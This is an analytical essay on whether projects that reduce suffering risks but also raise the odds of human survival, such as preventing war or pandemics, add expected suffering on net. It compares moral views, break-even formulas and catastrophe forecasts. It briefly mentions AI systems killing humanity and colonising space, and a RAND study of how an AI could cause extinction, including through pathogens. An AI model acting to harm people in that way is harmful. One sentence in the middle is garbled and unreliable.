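# When work to improve the long-term future also makes human survival more likely: side effects that divide suffering-focused and other longtermists

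## Why survival divides longtermists who agree on much else

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in deciding what to do now. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, refer to effects thousands or even millions of years away. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend the stronger thesis that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the period starting about a century from now.

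Longtermists disagree about what would make the far future good. Some want a large and happy civilisation, and for them human extinction would be a disaster mainly because it would rule out that happiness. Others mainly want to prevent suffering, and their attitude to humanity's survival depends on how much suffering they expect the survivors to cause. The two groups still recommend many of the same projects, such as better political institutions and safer AI, but they start to disagree when one of those projects also makes humanity more likely to survive.

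### How different moral views rank an empty future

Classical utilitarianism holds that one should maximise total happiness minus total suffering, counting both equally. *Elements and Types of Utilitarianism* lists two elements that distinguish classical utilitarianism from other utilitarian theories. The first is hedonism, the view that well-being consists of good and bad experiences. The second is the total view of population ethics, the view that creating a happy person adds value just as making an existing person happier does.

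Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritize preventing suffering, especially intense suffering, over creating happiness. The best-known are forms of negative utilitarianism, which the philosopher Toby Ord sorts into four strengths in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013) before arguing against all of them. Comparing two futures shows how they differ. One contains no sentient beings. The other is vast, and of every hundred beings in it, ninety-nine live wonderfully and one lives in extreme misery. A wonderful life scores +1 and a miserable one −1, before any view applies its own weights.

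| View | What it holds | Which future it prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | Happiness and suffering count equally | Vast: 99 − 1 leaves +98 per hundred beings |
| Absolute negative utilitarianism | Only suffering counts | Empty |
| Lexical negative utilitarianism | Both count, but no amount of happiness outweighs any suffering | Empty, even if the only suffering were a pinprick |
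| Lexical threshold negative utilitarianism | There is some amount of suffering that no happiness can outweigh | Empty if the misery passes the threshold; below it, the vast future can win |
| Weighted (Ord's "weak") negative utilitarianism | Both count, but suffering counts more | Vast if suffering counts less than 99 times as much as happiness, empty if it counts more |

One suffering-focused view not in this table is the Asymmetry, which holds that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy life is at best neutral. If one future life in a hundred is miserable and the rest are happy, someone who holds this view prefers an empty future, because the happy lives can't make up for the miserable one. That person can still care a great deal about the happiness of people who already exist.

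Forecasts matter most on the weighted view. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, gives a general rule based on a person's exchange rate, the amount of happiness they think can make up for a given amount of suffering. Work against extinction is good by that person's values only if the expected ratio of future happiness to future suffering is higher than their exchange rate. In the example the ratio is 99 to 1. Some prominent effective altruists told Althaus and Gloor privately that they expected a million to one, and at that ratio even someone who gives suffering a thousand times the weight of happiness should welcome the vast future. Althaus and Gloor accept that the ratio is above one, plausibly by quite a bit, but they think a million is far too high. They argue that nobody has the evidence for so extreme a forecast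 and that unknown unknowns should pull it back towards one to one.

Ord objects that no natural unit puts happiness and suffering on one scale, so "99 times as much" means nothing until someone defines a unit of each. (The +1 and −1 above are stipulations of this sort.) He adds that if the unit is how much an experience contributes to a person's own well-being, then trades that people gladly make in their own lives, such as accepting five units of suffering for ten of happiness, are wrong on the weighted view. Defenders of suffering-focused views dispute Ord's treatment. Knutsson (2016) complains that Ord makes strong claims without caveats or references to the published replies, and the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* calls some of his claims about the theory misleading. The worry about units does seem a good reason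 to distrust any precise exchange rate, but it is a much weaker objection to the absolute and lexical views, which need no exchange rate.

Gloor proposes a coarser division for choosing projects. A view is *downside-focused* if, given what we know about the world, it implies that we should mainly make bad things less likely, and *upside-focused* if it implies that we should mainly bring about good things. The labels therefore depend partly on facts. Gloor thinks classical utilitarianism is normally upside-focused because there is more happiness to create than suffering to prevent, but it would be downside-focused for a classical utilitarian who became convinced that the future would be dreadful. A view that gives suffering only mildly more weight is grouped with classical utilitarianism. Gloor's rough guess is that a view becomes downside-focused when it counts extreme suffering a hundred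 times, or maybe a thousand times, as heavily as the best happiness, but Gloor warns against relying on the number.

### Why expansion dominates the sums

Expansion means that beings or machines from Earth settle space, whether or not humans are among them. Nearly all the happiness and suffering that longtermists expect lies in futures with expansion, because those futures could hold far more lives. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) estimates the number of future lives by multiplying how long civilisation might last by how many lives it could support per century. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammalian species, roughly 10¹⁴ people are still to come. Settling the Solar System raises that to 10²⁷, since the Sun puts out about two billion times the energy that reaches Earth. Settling the Milky Way gives 10³⁶, or 10⁴⁵ if minds can run on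 computers.

Newberry offers these estimates as rough illustrations, and they shouldn't be read as predictions. But they differ so much that even a small chance of the largest scenario outweighs the rest in the expected number of future lives. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 0.01% credence in biological humans filling the Milky Way adds at least 10³² to that number.

The same arithmetic applies to misery. If only one in a million of those Milky Way lives were miserable, a 0.01% chance of settlement would still contribute 10²⁶ miserable lives in expectation, a trillion times the total number of lives in the Earth-bound future. Someone who cares mostly about suffering therefore has to care about anything that changes the probability of expansion, however pleasant the average life in an expanded civilisation would be.

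Such a person fears what is usually called an s-risk, a risk of suffering on a scale that is significant relative to all expected future suffering. Even a future that most people would call a triumph can contain an s-risk. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones.

Human extinction means that all humans die and leave no human descendants. It would not necessarily prevent expansion into space, because AI systems that had killed or outlived humans could still settle it.

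### The case that survival adds suffering

Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, estimates a probability of about 70% that humans or their successors will cause more suffering than they reduce if they colonise space. The estimate leaves out happiness. Tomasik describes several ways this could happen. People might seed other planets with wildlife, most of which would die painfully and young. They might run simulations of evolution or warfare detailed enough that the creatures inside them feel something. Advanced AI might rely on enormous numbers of learning subroutines that resemble the pain systems in our brains closely enough to suffer. There may also be ways that no one has thought of.

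Most of these have a hopeful counterpart. Colonists could also relieve suffering, for instance by helping wild animals on other worlds, which the philosopher David Pearce calls "cosmic rescue missions". Tomasik replies that total suffering would probably still rise, even if every reachable planet were full of miserable animals and the colonists were committed to saving them. Life on a planet captures a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilisation that harvests the rest can run orders of magnitude more computation than biology ever did. Total suffering would fall only if the share of suffering in that new computation were exceedingly low.

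This seems to me-too-neat objections aside the most serious part of the case, since it needs no cruelty and no unusual bad luck.

This assumes that computations can suffer, which philosophers dispute. Gloor replies that at these scales, even a 5% or lower credence in this possibility would mean a lot of expected suffering.

The Industrial Revolution is a partial precedent. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* compares space settlement with it, because it made people much richer but also made factory farming possible. Farmers have killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat every year since 1970, and by 2020 they were killing about 70 billion a year. But the guide also says that very few agents want suffering for its own sake, that health and life satisfaction have improved, and that cultivated meat may yet remove the demand for factory farms.

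Gloor guesses that a near-utopia is about forty times less likely than the wide range of settled futures with much less happiness. Gloor also thinks that futures of almost constant misery are very rare, and that the future is probably good on balance by the standards of anyone who values happiness about as much as the absence of suffering. So Gloor and a classical utilitarian could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether survival is good.

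### Causing suffering and failing to relieve it

Gloor distinguishes s-risks *by action*, where our civilisation causes the suffering, from s-risks *by omission*, where vast suffering exists elsewhere and we fail to relieve it. Without expansion into space, s-risks by action almost disappear. Gloor's one exception is a civilisation that stays on Earth and spends all of the planet's energy on suffering computations, and even that is tiny compared with doing the same around every star. S-risks by omission would remain, and extinction would make them worse by removing a possible rescuer.

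Gloor thinks the first kind matters more. The observable universe looks empty, so there may be nobody to rescue, and a rescue would require compassionate people to be firmly in control of the future, which is far from assured. But the argument from emptiness is weaker than it looks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide points out that the absence of visible civilisations does not rule out sentient animals on the Milky Way's possibly billions of habitable planets.

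Human survival might also reduce suffering if aliens would otherwise settle our region of space and treat sentient beings worse than we would. In Tomasik's example, colonisation guided by human values scores −0.5, colonisation by aliens scores −1, and P is the probability that aliens come if we do not expand. Human colonisation is then better whenever P is above 0.5. But blind competition or a rogue AI, rather than human values, may end up directing expansion from Earth. If the chance of that is 50% and it also scores −1, expansion from Earth averages −0.75, and P must be above 0.75 for expansion to be better. Tomasik finds a probability that high hard to defend, but gives this calculation as a main reason for remaining unsure whether expansion from Earth is good or bad.

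### Projects that both sides support

Baumann (2020), in *Common ground for longtermists*, lists work that almost all longtermists can endorse:

- improving values, including concern for animals and possibly for digital minds;
- avoiding large-scale conflict and making compromise easier;
- foresight about powerful technologies, with the safety and governance of AI as the prime example;
- better political systems, including safeguards against malevolent leaders and permanent totalitarian rule.

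Gloor's own list is much the same but adds better institutional decision-making. These are shared interventions, meaning projects that both suffering-focused and classical utilitarian longtermists appear to have reason to support.

Baumann describes the common ground as an interest in improving the long-term future "assuming civilisation does not go extinct". That assumption does a lot of work. Conflict between great powers, on Baumann's own account, raises the risk of s-risks and also the risk of extinction, so a project that prevents such a war changes how good the future is and how likely there is to be one. Althaus and Gloor notice the same double effect in work on global stability and in some AI safety research. The problem for a suffering-focused supporter then runs as follows:

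1. The project reduces s-risk in futures where civilisation survives and expands.
2. The project also makes survival, and with it expansion, more likely.
3. Survival raises some s-risks, chiefly those by action.

So the project could raise or lower expected suffering on net. It doesn't follow from the three steps that the third outweighs the first. A large improvement in the quality of the future could easily make up for a slight rise in the chance of having one.

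The steps also don't recommend working against survival. Declining to fund a project leaves others free to pursue it, which is very different from obstructing them or making extinction more likely. Gloor says outright that downside-focused altruists should not increase extinction risks. Tomasik would let others pursue their spacefaring hopes in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering. Althaus and Gloor want suffering reducers to complement efforts at survival instead of fighting them, largely because they expect cooperation to serve both sides better.

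## How to tell whether a side effect reverses the verdict

Whether a shared intervention adds suffering on balance depends on how much more likely it makes expansion and on how much it improves the futures in which expansion happens. The philosopher William MacAskill uses a simple model that separates these two effects. He built it for a different argument, but with small changes it works for suffering too.

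### Surviving times Flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, asks whether longtermists should try to prevent catastrophes this century or to improve the futures in which we avoid them. MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell give the mathematics in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) (Forethought is the research organisation that published both). They approximate the expected value of the future as a product:

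EV ≈ S × F

S, for Surviving, is the probability that we get through this century without an event that all but guarantees a future of near-zero value. F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if no such event ever happens. Extinction has a value of zero, and a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 100%.

The product comes from a standard expected-value sum. Extinction has zero value by stipulation, so futures in which we don't survive this century add nothing to the sum. Futures in which we survive this century but not later ones add almost nothing, because longtermists expect almost all value to lie much further ahead. What remains is the chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving later centuries and by the value of the future if we do both. MacAskill and Trammell leave out the chance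 of surviving later centuries because they assume that nobody can change it, which makes it the same constant for every action.

If S is 80% and F is 10%, which is close to MacAskill's own view, the future is worth 8% of the best feasible one. Raising S by one percentage point brings that to 8.1%, while raising F by one point brings it to 8.8%, a gain eight times as large.

Many actions change both factors. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, split the effect of such an action into two terms. Write P₀ and P₁ for the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe without and with the action, and K₀ and K₁ for the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. The action's total effect is

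(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

They call the first term existential impact and the second trajectory impact. In one of their examples, small terrorist groups can kill everyone on Earth with advanced bioweapons, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero. The government would also lock in more authoritarian control and make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If the future is worth 100 without the government, the existential impact is +1 and the trajectory impact is −5, so founding the government is a mistake.

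A suffering-focused longtermist worries about the reverse case, in which a project improves the future but does harm by making human survival more likely. MacAskill and Trammell's version excludes this case because they assume that F is positive, which makes any increase in S good. Their S is also the wrong probability for this purpose, because they treat any future within 0.1 percentage points of zero value as a failure to survive, even a galaxy in which enormous happiness and enormous suffering cancel out. S-risks affect F in their scheme, but happiness elsewhere can offset the suffering and so hide it.

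### The break-even point

Both difficulties go away if we count suffering instead of value. Let p be the probability that civilisation survives and expands, and let D be conditional suffering, the suffering expected in the future given that survival and expansion happen. Expected suffering is then p × D. (This leaves out suffering that would occur without humanity, which makes the side effect smaller.)

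A shared intervention raises p by some fraction a, its survival side effect, and cuts D by some fraction b. Expected suffering afterwards is p(1 + a) × D(1 − b), which is less than before only if

b > a / (1 + a)

The right-hand side, a/(1 + a), is the break-even point, the fall in conditional suffering that exactly cancels the suffering added by the side effect. It equals the share of the total probability of expansion that the intervention added. If that share is a fifth, conditional suffering has to fall by more than a fifth to outweigh the side effect.

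Both a and b are proportions. If an intervention raises the chance of survival from 50% to 51%, a is 2%, because one percentage point is 2% of 50%. Because a is a proportion, we also don't need to know how likely expansion is once we survive. Whether that chance is 30% or 3%, it multiplies p both before and after the intervention, so a stays the same unless the intervention changes that chance too.

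The initial risk of extinction does matter. The table gives the break-even point for an intervention that halves that risk.

| Extinction risk | Chance of survival | a | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% → 0.5% | 99% → 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10% → 5% | 90% → 95% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| 20% → 10% | 80% → 90% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| 50% → 25% | 50% → 75% | 50% | 33.3% |
| 90% → 45% | 10% → 55% | 450% | 81.8% |

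In the last row, 45 of every 55 surviving futures exist only because of the intervention, so b has to be above 82%. Someone who thinks we are nearly doomed therefore has far more reason to worry about the side effect than someone who thinks extinction is unlikely, even if they agree about how bad the future would be. D has dropped out of the formula, so a person who expects a trillion times as much misery as you do reaches the same verdict from the same a and b, though the stakes will seem a trillion times higher to them.

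No real project is likely to halve extinction risk by itself. One that lowered the risk from 20% to 19.9% would have an a of 0.125%, and for effects that small, the break-even point is almost equal to a. So the test is whether the project improves the future by a larger percentage than it raises the chance of having one.

### Views that also value happiness

The formula so far counts only suffering. A weighted view also counts the happiness that extra survival brings. Let H be the happiness expected given survival and expansion, and let w be the weight of a unit of suffering relative to a unit of happiness. The future is then worth p × (H − wD).

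If H = 100, D = 10 and p = 0.5, anyone whose w is above 10 thinks survival is bad, because the 10 units of suffering then outweigh the 100 units of happiness. With these values, a project with a = 2% and b = 1% raises p to 0.51 and lowers D to 9.9. Expected happiness rises from 50 to 51, and expected suffering rises from 5 to 5.049 because b is below the break-even point of 1.96%. The project therefore adds 1 unit of expected happiness and 0.049 units of expected suffering, which does more harm than good only if w is above 1/0.049, or about 20.4.

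Someone who gives suffering a weight of 15 would judge the project good even though it makes survival more likely and they consider survival bad. For this person, survival is worth 100 − 150 = −50, so raising its probability by one percentage point lowers expected value by 0.5. But the project also removes 0.1 units of suffering from the future if we survive, which adds 0.51 × 0.1 × 15 = 0.765. The project's net value is therefore 0.265.

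Someone who thinks survival is bad is therefore justified in rejecting a project that makes survival more likely only if that side effect is large compared with the improvement in quality. If the rest of the example stays the same, the weight at which someone should reject the project depends on b as follows.

| Fall in conditional suffering (b) | Reject the project if w is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
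| 0.5% | 13.4 |
| 1% | 20.4 |
| 1.5% | 42.6 |
| 1.9% | about 323 |
| 1.96% or more | no weight is high enough |

"Survival is bad" and "reject the project" are equivalent only in the first row, where the project does nothing except raise the chance of survival. The example also assumes that the project leaves H unchanged, which is unfavorable to the project. If the project also raised H by 1%, the threshold would rise from 20.4 to 30.8.

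In general, the threshold is (H/D) × a/(a − b − ab), as long as b is below the break-even point. Ord's objection about units applies to H/D but not to the other factor, which is about 2.04 in the example. Whatever units we choose, the weight needed to reject this project is about twice the weight needed to consider survival bad.

After allowing for moral uncertainty, MacAskill gives bads such as suffering roughly 4 to 10 times the weight of goods such as happiness. On the example's numbers, those weights make survival good or at worst neutral. Gloor roughly counts a view as downside-focused if it gives bads at least 100 times the weight of goods. Someone who uses a weight of 100 would reject the project if b were 1% and accept it if b were 1.9%, so their verdict can depend on a difference in b that nobody could measure.

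There is some reason to expect b to be small. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* points out that a 10% chance that humanity flourishes can mean that flourishing depends on what people do today, or that we are about 90% sure humanity is effectively doomed and otherwise fairly sure flourishing is guaranteed. In the second case, people can influence much less. The essay estimates that allowing for this makes work on flourishing look about half as promising. That estimate may not apply to suffering, but a similar discount would cut a b of 1% to 0.5% and lower the threshold from 20.4 to 13.4.

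### The futures that an intervention saves

The extra futures probably aren't average ones, though everything above treats them as if they were. Trammell (2018), in *Which World Gets Saved*, points out that the value of the future in general can differ from its value given that we only just averted a catastrophe. Perhaps people will go on becoming more peaceful until war disappears, or perhaps violent impulses will keep producing world wars and mass torture however favourable conditions become. Deflecting an asteroid saves both kinds of world equally, but preventing a war that would have killed everyone mostly saves the violent kind. An altruist who thinks the peaceful future more likely, and the violent one terrible, could therefore expect the future to be good overall and still think it better not to prevent that war.

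MacAskill and Trammell give a numerical example. The world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of existential catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. Before any intervention they put F at 10%. (Strictly it should be 12%, since well-run worlds survive more often.) Suppose we then learn that we prevented a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Badly run worlds produce 95% of the catastrophes, so we are almost certainly in one, and our estimate of F falls to 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe was therefore worth about a fifth of what we had expected. They add that on some moral views F given a successful rescue could be negative, because worlds with a high risk of catastrophe may also have a high risk of threats and astronomical suffering. Averting the catastrophe would then be bad even though the future is, in expectation, better than extinction.

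If the extra futures contain k times as much suffering as the futures that would have happened anyway, the break-even condition must be corrected to b > ka/(1 + ka). Suppose a well-run world contains 1 unit of suffering if it survives and a badly run world 5 units, and halving the risk in both kinds of world raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90%. In this example, the average future that would have happened anyway contains 2.55 units and the average extra future contains 4.8, so k is about 1.9. The break-even point is 11.1% under the simple formula and 19% under the corrected one.

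How far k departs from 1 is debatable. One reader of Trammell's essay objected that many catastrophes would be accidents, which are weak evidence about how violent the future will be. Another pointed out that behaviour depends heavily on circumstances, so a leader nearly starting a nuclear war is also weak evidence about how people will behave in the long term. MacAskill and Trammell describe a case in which rescued worlds are better than average. If AI can get a great deal of capability from a given amount of computation, AI takeover is more likely, but each unit of computation can also produce more value. They think this consideration is weaker than the one about badly run worlds. It also offers suffering reducers little reassurance, because computation that can produce more value can presumably produce more suffering too.

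For shared interventions, k could also be below 1. Trammell asks how we should think about efforts that start far "upstream", such as making people more cooperative in general. If such an effort prevents a war, it does so because people became more cooperative, so its success is some evidence that the saved world will go well. With k at 0.5, the break-even point in the example would be 5.9%, about half the uncorrected figure. An intervention that prevents extinction *by* improving civilisation therefore has a lower break-even point than one that improves civilisation and separately happens to prevent extinction.

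### Disasters that expansion might outlast

Many catastrophes would leave survivors, who might rebuild and expand later under worse conditions. Preventing such an event changes the chance of expansion and the quality of the future together, and there is a simpler test for this case. Let q be the probability that the event ends expansion for good. If expansion happens in spite of the event, let the future be m times as bad as it would have been. Without the event, expected suffering is some amount X. With the event, it is (1 − q) × mX. Preventing the event reduces suffering only if

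m(1 − q) > 1

If the event has a 10% chance of ending expansion, prevention reduces expected suffering only if the futures where expansion survives the event are at least 1.11 times as bad as the future without it. At 50% they must be twice as bad, and at 90% ten times. The probability that the event happens affects how much prevention changes expected suffering, but not whether prevention raises or lowers it.

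The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) gives reasons to think m is likely to be above 1. Engineered pathogens, nuclear war or a financial collapse could make further wars more likely. That could speed up races between nations to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what humans can do) and leave less room for compromise between people with different values. Everyone, including suffering reducers, would then get less of what they want. For these reasons even pure negative utilitarians may oppose catastrophic risks, though the essay calls the question "quite unsettled".

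Under this test, a suffering reducer should want to prevent a financial collapse if it would make the future even slightly worse, because a collapse has almost no chance of ending expansion. For a pathogen that would probably kill everyone, m would have to be very large for prevention to reduce suffering. If survivors learned from a disaster and built a more careful civilisation, m would be below 1, and preventing the disaster would add suffering however small q was.

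People who also value happiness can make the same comparison using net value instead of suffering. Those who think the future would be good without the event and bad after it can conclude that preventing the event is right whatever the value of q.

### Extinction and astronomical suffering as competing risks

Extinction and astronomical suffering could each come at any time, and if extinction came first, the suffering could not happen. Effective altruists have modelled this by giving each outcome a hazard, which is the probability that it happens in a given period if neither has happened yet. The hazard is 20c for extinction and c for astronomical suffering, where c is some small number, and whichever happens first is permanent. These hazards are made up, so the percentages calculated from them below are not forecasts.

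In the long run, either extinction or astronomical suffering must happen. The chance that it is astronomical suffering equals that hazard's share of the total, c/21c, or 4.8%. Halving the extinction hazard raises this chance to 1 in 11, or 9.1%, even though the suffering hazard stays the same. Halving the suffering hazard instead lowers the chance to 2.4%.

A shared intervention might halve both the risk of extinction and the risk of astronomical suffering. The eventual chance of astronomical suffering is then 4.8% again, because halving both risks delays the two outcomes without changing which is likely to come first. The intervention therefore leaves that chance unchanged, even though it sounds like a success on every view.

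This result depends on the race having no other possible end. Suppose that civilisation can also reach a state secure against both extinction and astronomical suffering, and that the hazard of reaching it is 19c. The chance of eventual astronomical suffering is now 1 in 40, or 2.5%, and halving the extinction and suffering hazards cuts it to 1.7%, because civilisation has more time to reach safety. With an extinction hazard e and a safety hazard g, an intervention that cuts extinction risk by a fraction x must cut the suffering hazard by a fraction greater than x × e/(e + g) to lower the chance of eventual astronomical suffering. This threshold is x if safety is impossible, and about half of x with the numbers here.

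These figures also assume that the reductions are permanent, which is a strong assumption for any project. To show how much it matters, the table compares permanent reductions with reductions that last a hundred years and then disappear. It sets c at 0.01% a year, which makes the extinction hazard 0.2% a year, or about 18% over a century.

| Hazard halved | No safe state, permanent | No safe state, 100 years | Safe state, permanent | Safe state, 100 years |
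|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.8% | 4.8% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Extinction | 9.1% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| Astronomical suffering | 2.4% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| Both | 4.8% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.3% |

Assuming that the reductions are permanent exaggerates both effects, but if there is no safe state, it exaggerates the side effect more than the benefit. Permanently halving the extinction hazard raises s-risk by 4.3 percentage points, nearly twice the 2.3 points by which permanently halving the suffering hazard lowers it. If the reductions last a century, the two effects are almost the same size, at a little over 0.4 points each.

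The eventual chance of astronomical suffering also leaves out when it would happen. Even without a safe state, halving both hazards cuts the chance of astronomical suffering within the first century from 0.90% to 0.47%. The value of that delay depends on whether later generations will be better at preventing suffering than we are. If so, the model should include a safe state or a falling hazard.

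The model's least realistic assumption is probably that hazards are constant. S-risks by action almost disappear without expansion into space, so the suffering hazard should be close to zero today and much higher once settlement begins. Preventing extinction before then makes it more likely that civilisation reaches settlement, and the break-even formula applies again. Halving an extinction hazard of 0.2% a year for a century raises the chance of surviving that century from 82% to 90%. An intervention that does this reduces total expected suffering only if it also cuts the suffering expected once settlement begins by more than 9.5%.

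## Preventing nuclear war and pandemics

Preventing nuclear wars and pandemics affects survival more directly than any other shared intervention, because these events could themselves kill everyone. Suffering-focused writers have estimated the size of this side effect on survival, and one of them, Tomasik, changed his mind about what it implies.

### Tomasik's argument and his reversal

In a 2013 Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik argued that even pure negative utilitarians have a reason to oppose catastrophes, because they could lead to wars and AI races. He based this partly on the history of nuclear weapons. The Second World War led to the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 130,000 people, and India and Pakistan both turned to nuclear weapons after conflicts with their neighbours. A government at war spends heavily on new weapons, takes risks to get them first and finds it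 hard to cooperate with rivals. Tomasik expected states racing to develop artificial general intelligence to act the same way, building whatever they could get to work and paying little attention to any suffering it caused.

He also expected catastrophes to make people's values worse, because frightened and desperate people care less about others, especially about computations that might be able to suffer. Today's society is humane by historical standards, so starting again would risk losing more than it might gain.

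In July 2015 he added a note saying he was now less hopeful about this argument, because some catastrophes, such as a malicious use of biotechnology, have a real chance of killing everyone relative to their chance of only causing mayhem and conflict. He therefore no longer supports efforts to reduce extinction risks other than those from AI, which he treats separately because most AI systems that wiped out humanity would colonise space anyway. He would rather see negative utilitarians promote suffering-focused ethics and study how to reduce wild-animal and far-future suffering. In the essay, he still maintains that suffering reducers should never support catastrophes, and should probably oppose them where doing so takes very few resources, because so many other people care about preventing them.

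The note revises Tomasik's view of how many catastrophes would cause human extinction, which people can at least try to estimate. It doesn't change the argument linking catastrophe to an arms race.

### How often a catastrophe would end expansion

Gloor guesses that a large-scale catastrophe from nuclear war or biotechnology would have an 80 to 93% chance of only delaying space settlement rather than preventing it. (A reader's comment quotes 80 to 90%, probably from an earlier version.) Gloor expects the figure to surprise people. Whether a catastrophe leaves a few survivors or none makes little difference to our own lives, so experts who warn that a war could end civilisation may not stress that some people would probably survive. Those people would still have domesticated crops and animals, and metals already mined. A shortage of fossil fuels would slow them down, but they would have a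 lot of time.

Gloor felt less knowledgeable about this than about the essay's other topics and mostly deferred to others, particularly researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Tomasik quotes a similar view from the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks that once survivors could share innovations and grow as fast as our farming ancestors did, humanity would regain its present population and productivity within twenty thousand years. Even that delay would hardly affect the eventual size of the future, since galaxies last for billions of years.

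Gloor infers from the recovery estimate that preventing all nuclear and biological catastrophes would make space settlement 10 to 20% more likely. This holds only if a catastrophe would otherwise be certain. If the chance of one is 10%, and 10 to 20% of catastrophes permanently prevent space settlement, preventing them all raises the chance of settlement by only one to two percentage points.

The benefits of prevention must also be discounted by the probability of the catastrophe, so that probability doesn't affect whether prevention reduces suffering overall. Under the earlier test, m(1 − q) > 1, Gloor's range means that prevention reduces suffering only if the rebuilt civilisation would contain at least 8 to 25% more suffering than ours.

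Gloor tentatively concludes that greater stability and better values do not make up for the higher chance of settlement. But weighing an undiscounted 10 to 20% against discounted benefits makes prevention look much worse than it is.

### What forecasters expect

The Center on Long-Term Risk essay reproduces results from the 2008 Global Catastrophic Risks Survey, in which the median estimate of the total risk of human extinction this century was 19%. Respondents also estimated how likely each type of disaster was to kill a billion people and how likely it was to kill everyone. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives a rough value for q.

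More recent figures come from a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about long-term risks. About half were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were experts in various fields. An event counted as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, which Bridget Williams wrote with the institute, gives the results for pathogens. The last column of the table shows how much more suffering the rebuilt civilisation must contain for prevention to reduce suffering.

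| Forecasters | Event by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied q | Rebuilt civilisation must be worse by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | Nuclear war | 10% | 1% | 10% | 11% |
| 2008 survey | Engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% | 20% | 25% |
| 2008 survey | Natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% | 1% | 1% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
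| Superforecasters, 2022 | Natural pathogen | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Experts, 2022 | Nuclear war | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| Experts, 2022 | Engineered pathogen | 3% | 1% | 33% | 50% |
| Experts, 2022 | Natural pathogen | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The 2008 figures for nuclear war and engineered pandemics imply recovery rates of 90% and 80%, very close to Gloor's guess. However, a ratio of two medians is a crude measure, and these ratios leave out survivors who never rebuild. Tomasik's essay included those figures from the start, so he could have seen from them in 2013 that engineered pandemics were a harder case.

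The gap between the two is much wider in the 2022 experts' estimates. These imply that preventing a nuclear war is worthwhile if the rebuilt civilisation would be at least 7.4% worse, while for an engineered pandemic the threshold is 50%. Tomasik's stated reason for changing his mind therefore supports withdrawing from work on engineered pathogens much more strongly than withdrawing from work on nuclear war, and it barely applies to natural pandemics.

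In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes how his team looked for ways an AI might exterminate humanity. They concluded that even launching every nuclear warhead would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, but they considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. However, someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality. The main obstacle to extinction would then be communities that isolated themselves.

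Climate scientists disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would put into the upper atmosphere, and therefore how severe the resulting "nuclear winter" and famine would be. In one model that ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), more than five billion people die after a war between Russia and the United States, while another model predicts much less soot. ÓhÉigeartaigh still thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave humanity less able to deal with other threats. Perhaps the worst case for a suffering reducer is "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in existing life, because preventing a disaster of that kind would mostly preserve futures that would otherwise not happen. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards mirror bacteria, because the bacteria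 might evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants.

It is hard to know which forecasters to trust. The superforecasters' and biorisk experts' estimates of extinction risk from engineered pathogens differ by a factor of a hundred, and only seven of those experts answered the final survey. Williams notes that the organisers recruited some experts for their interest in existential risk, so the experts may be more worried than their field as a whole. Accuracy on short-term questions does not settle the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up on the first 38 questions with known answers, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, found no significant correlation between that accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk.

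Both groups' forecasts imply a much smaller side effect on survival than 10 to 20%. Preventing every extinction from nuclear war or pathogens would raise the chance of survival by about 0.09 percentage points on the superforecasters' numbers and 1.6 on the experts'. If we apply Gloor's 7 to 20% chance that survivors never rebuild to every catastrophe in the table, the gain is 0.4 to 2.4 points. A real project would prevent only a small part of this risk.

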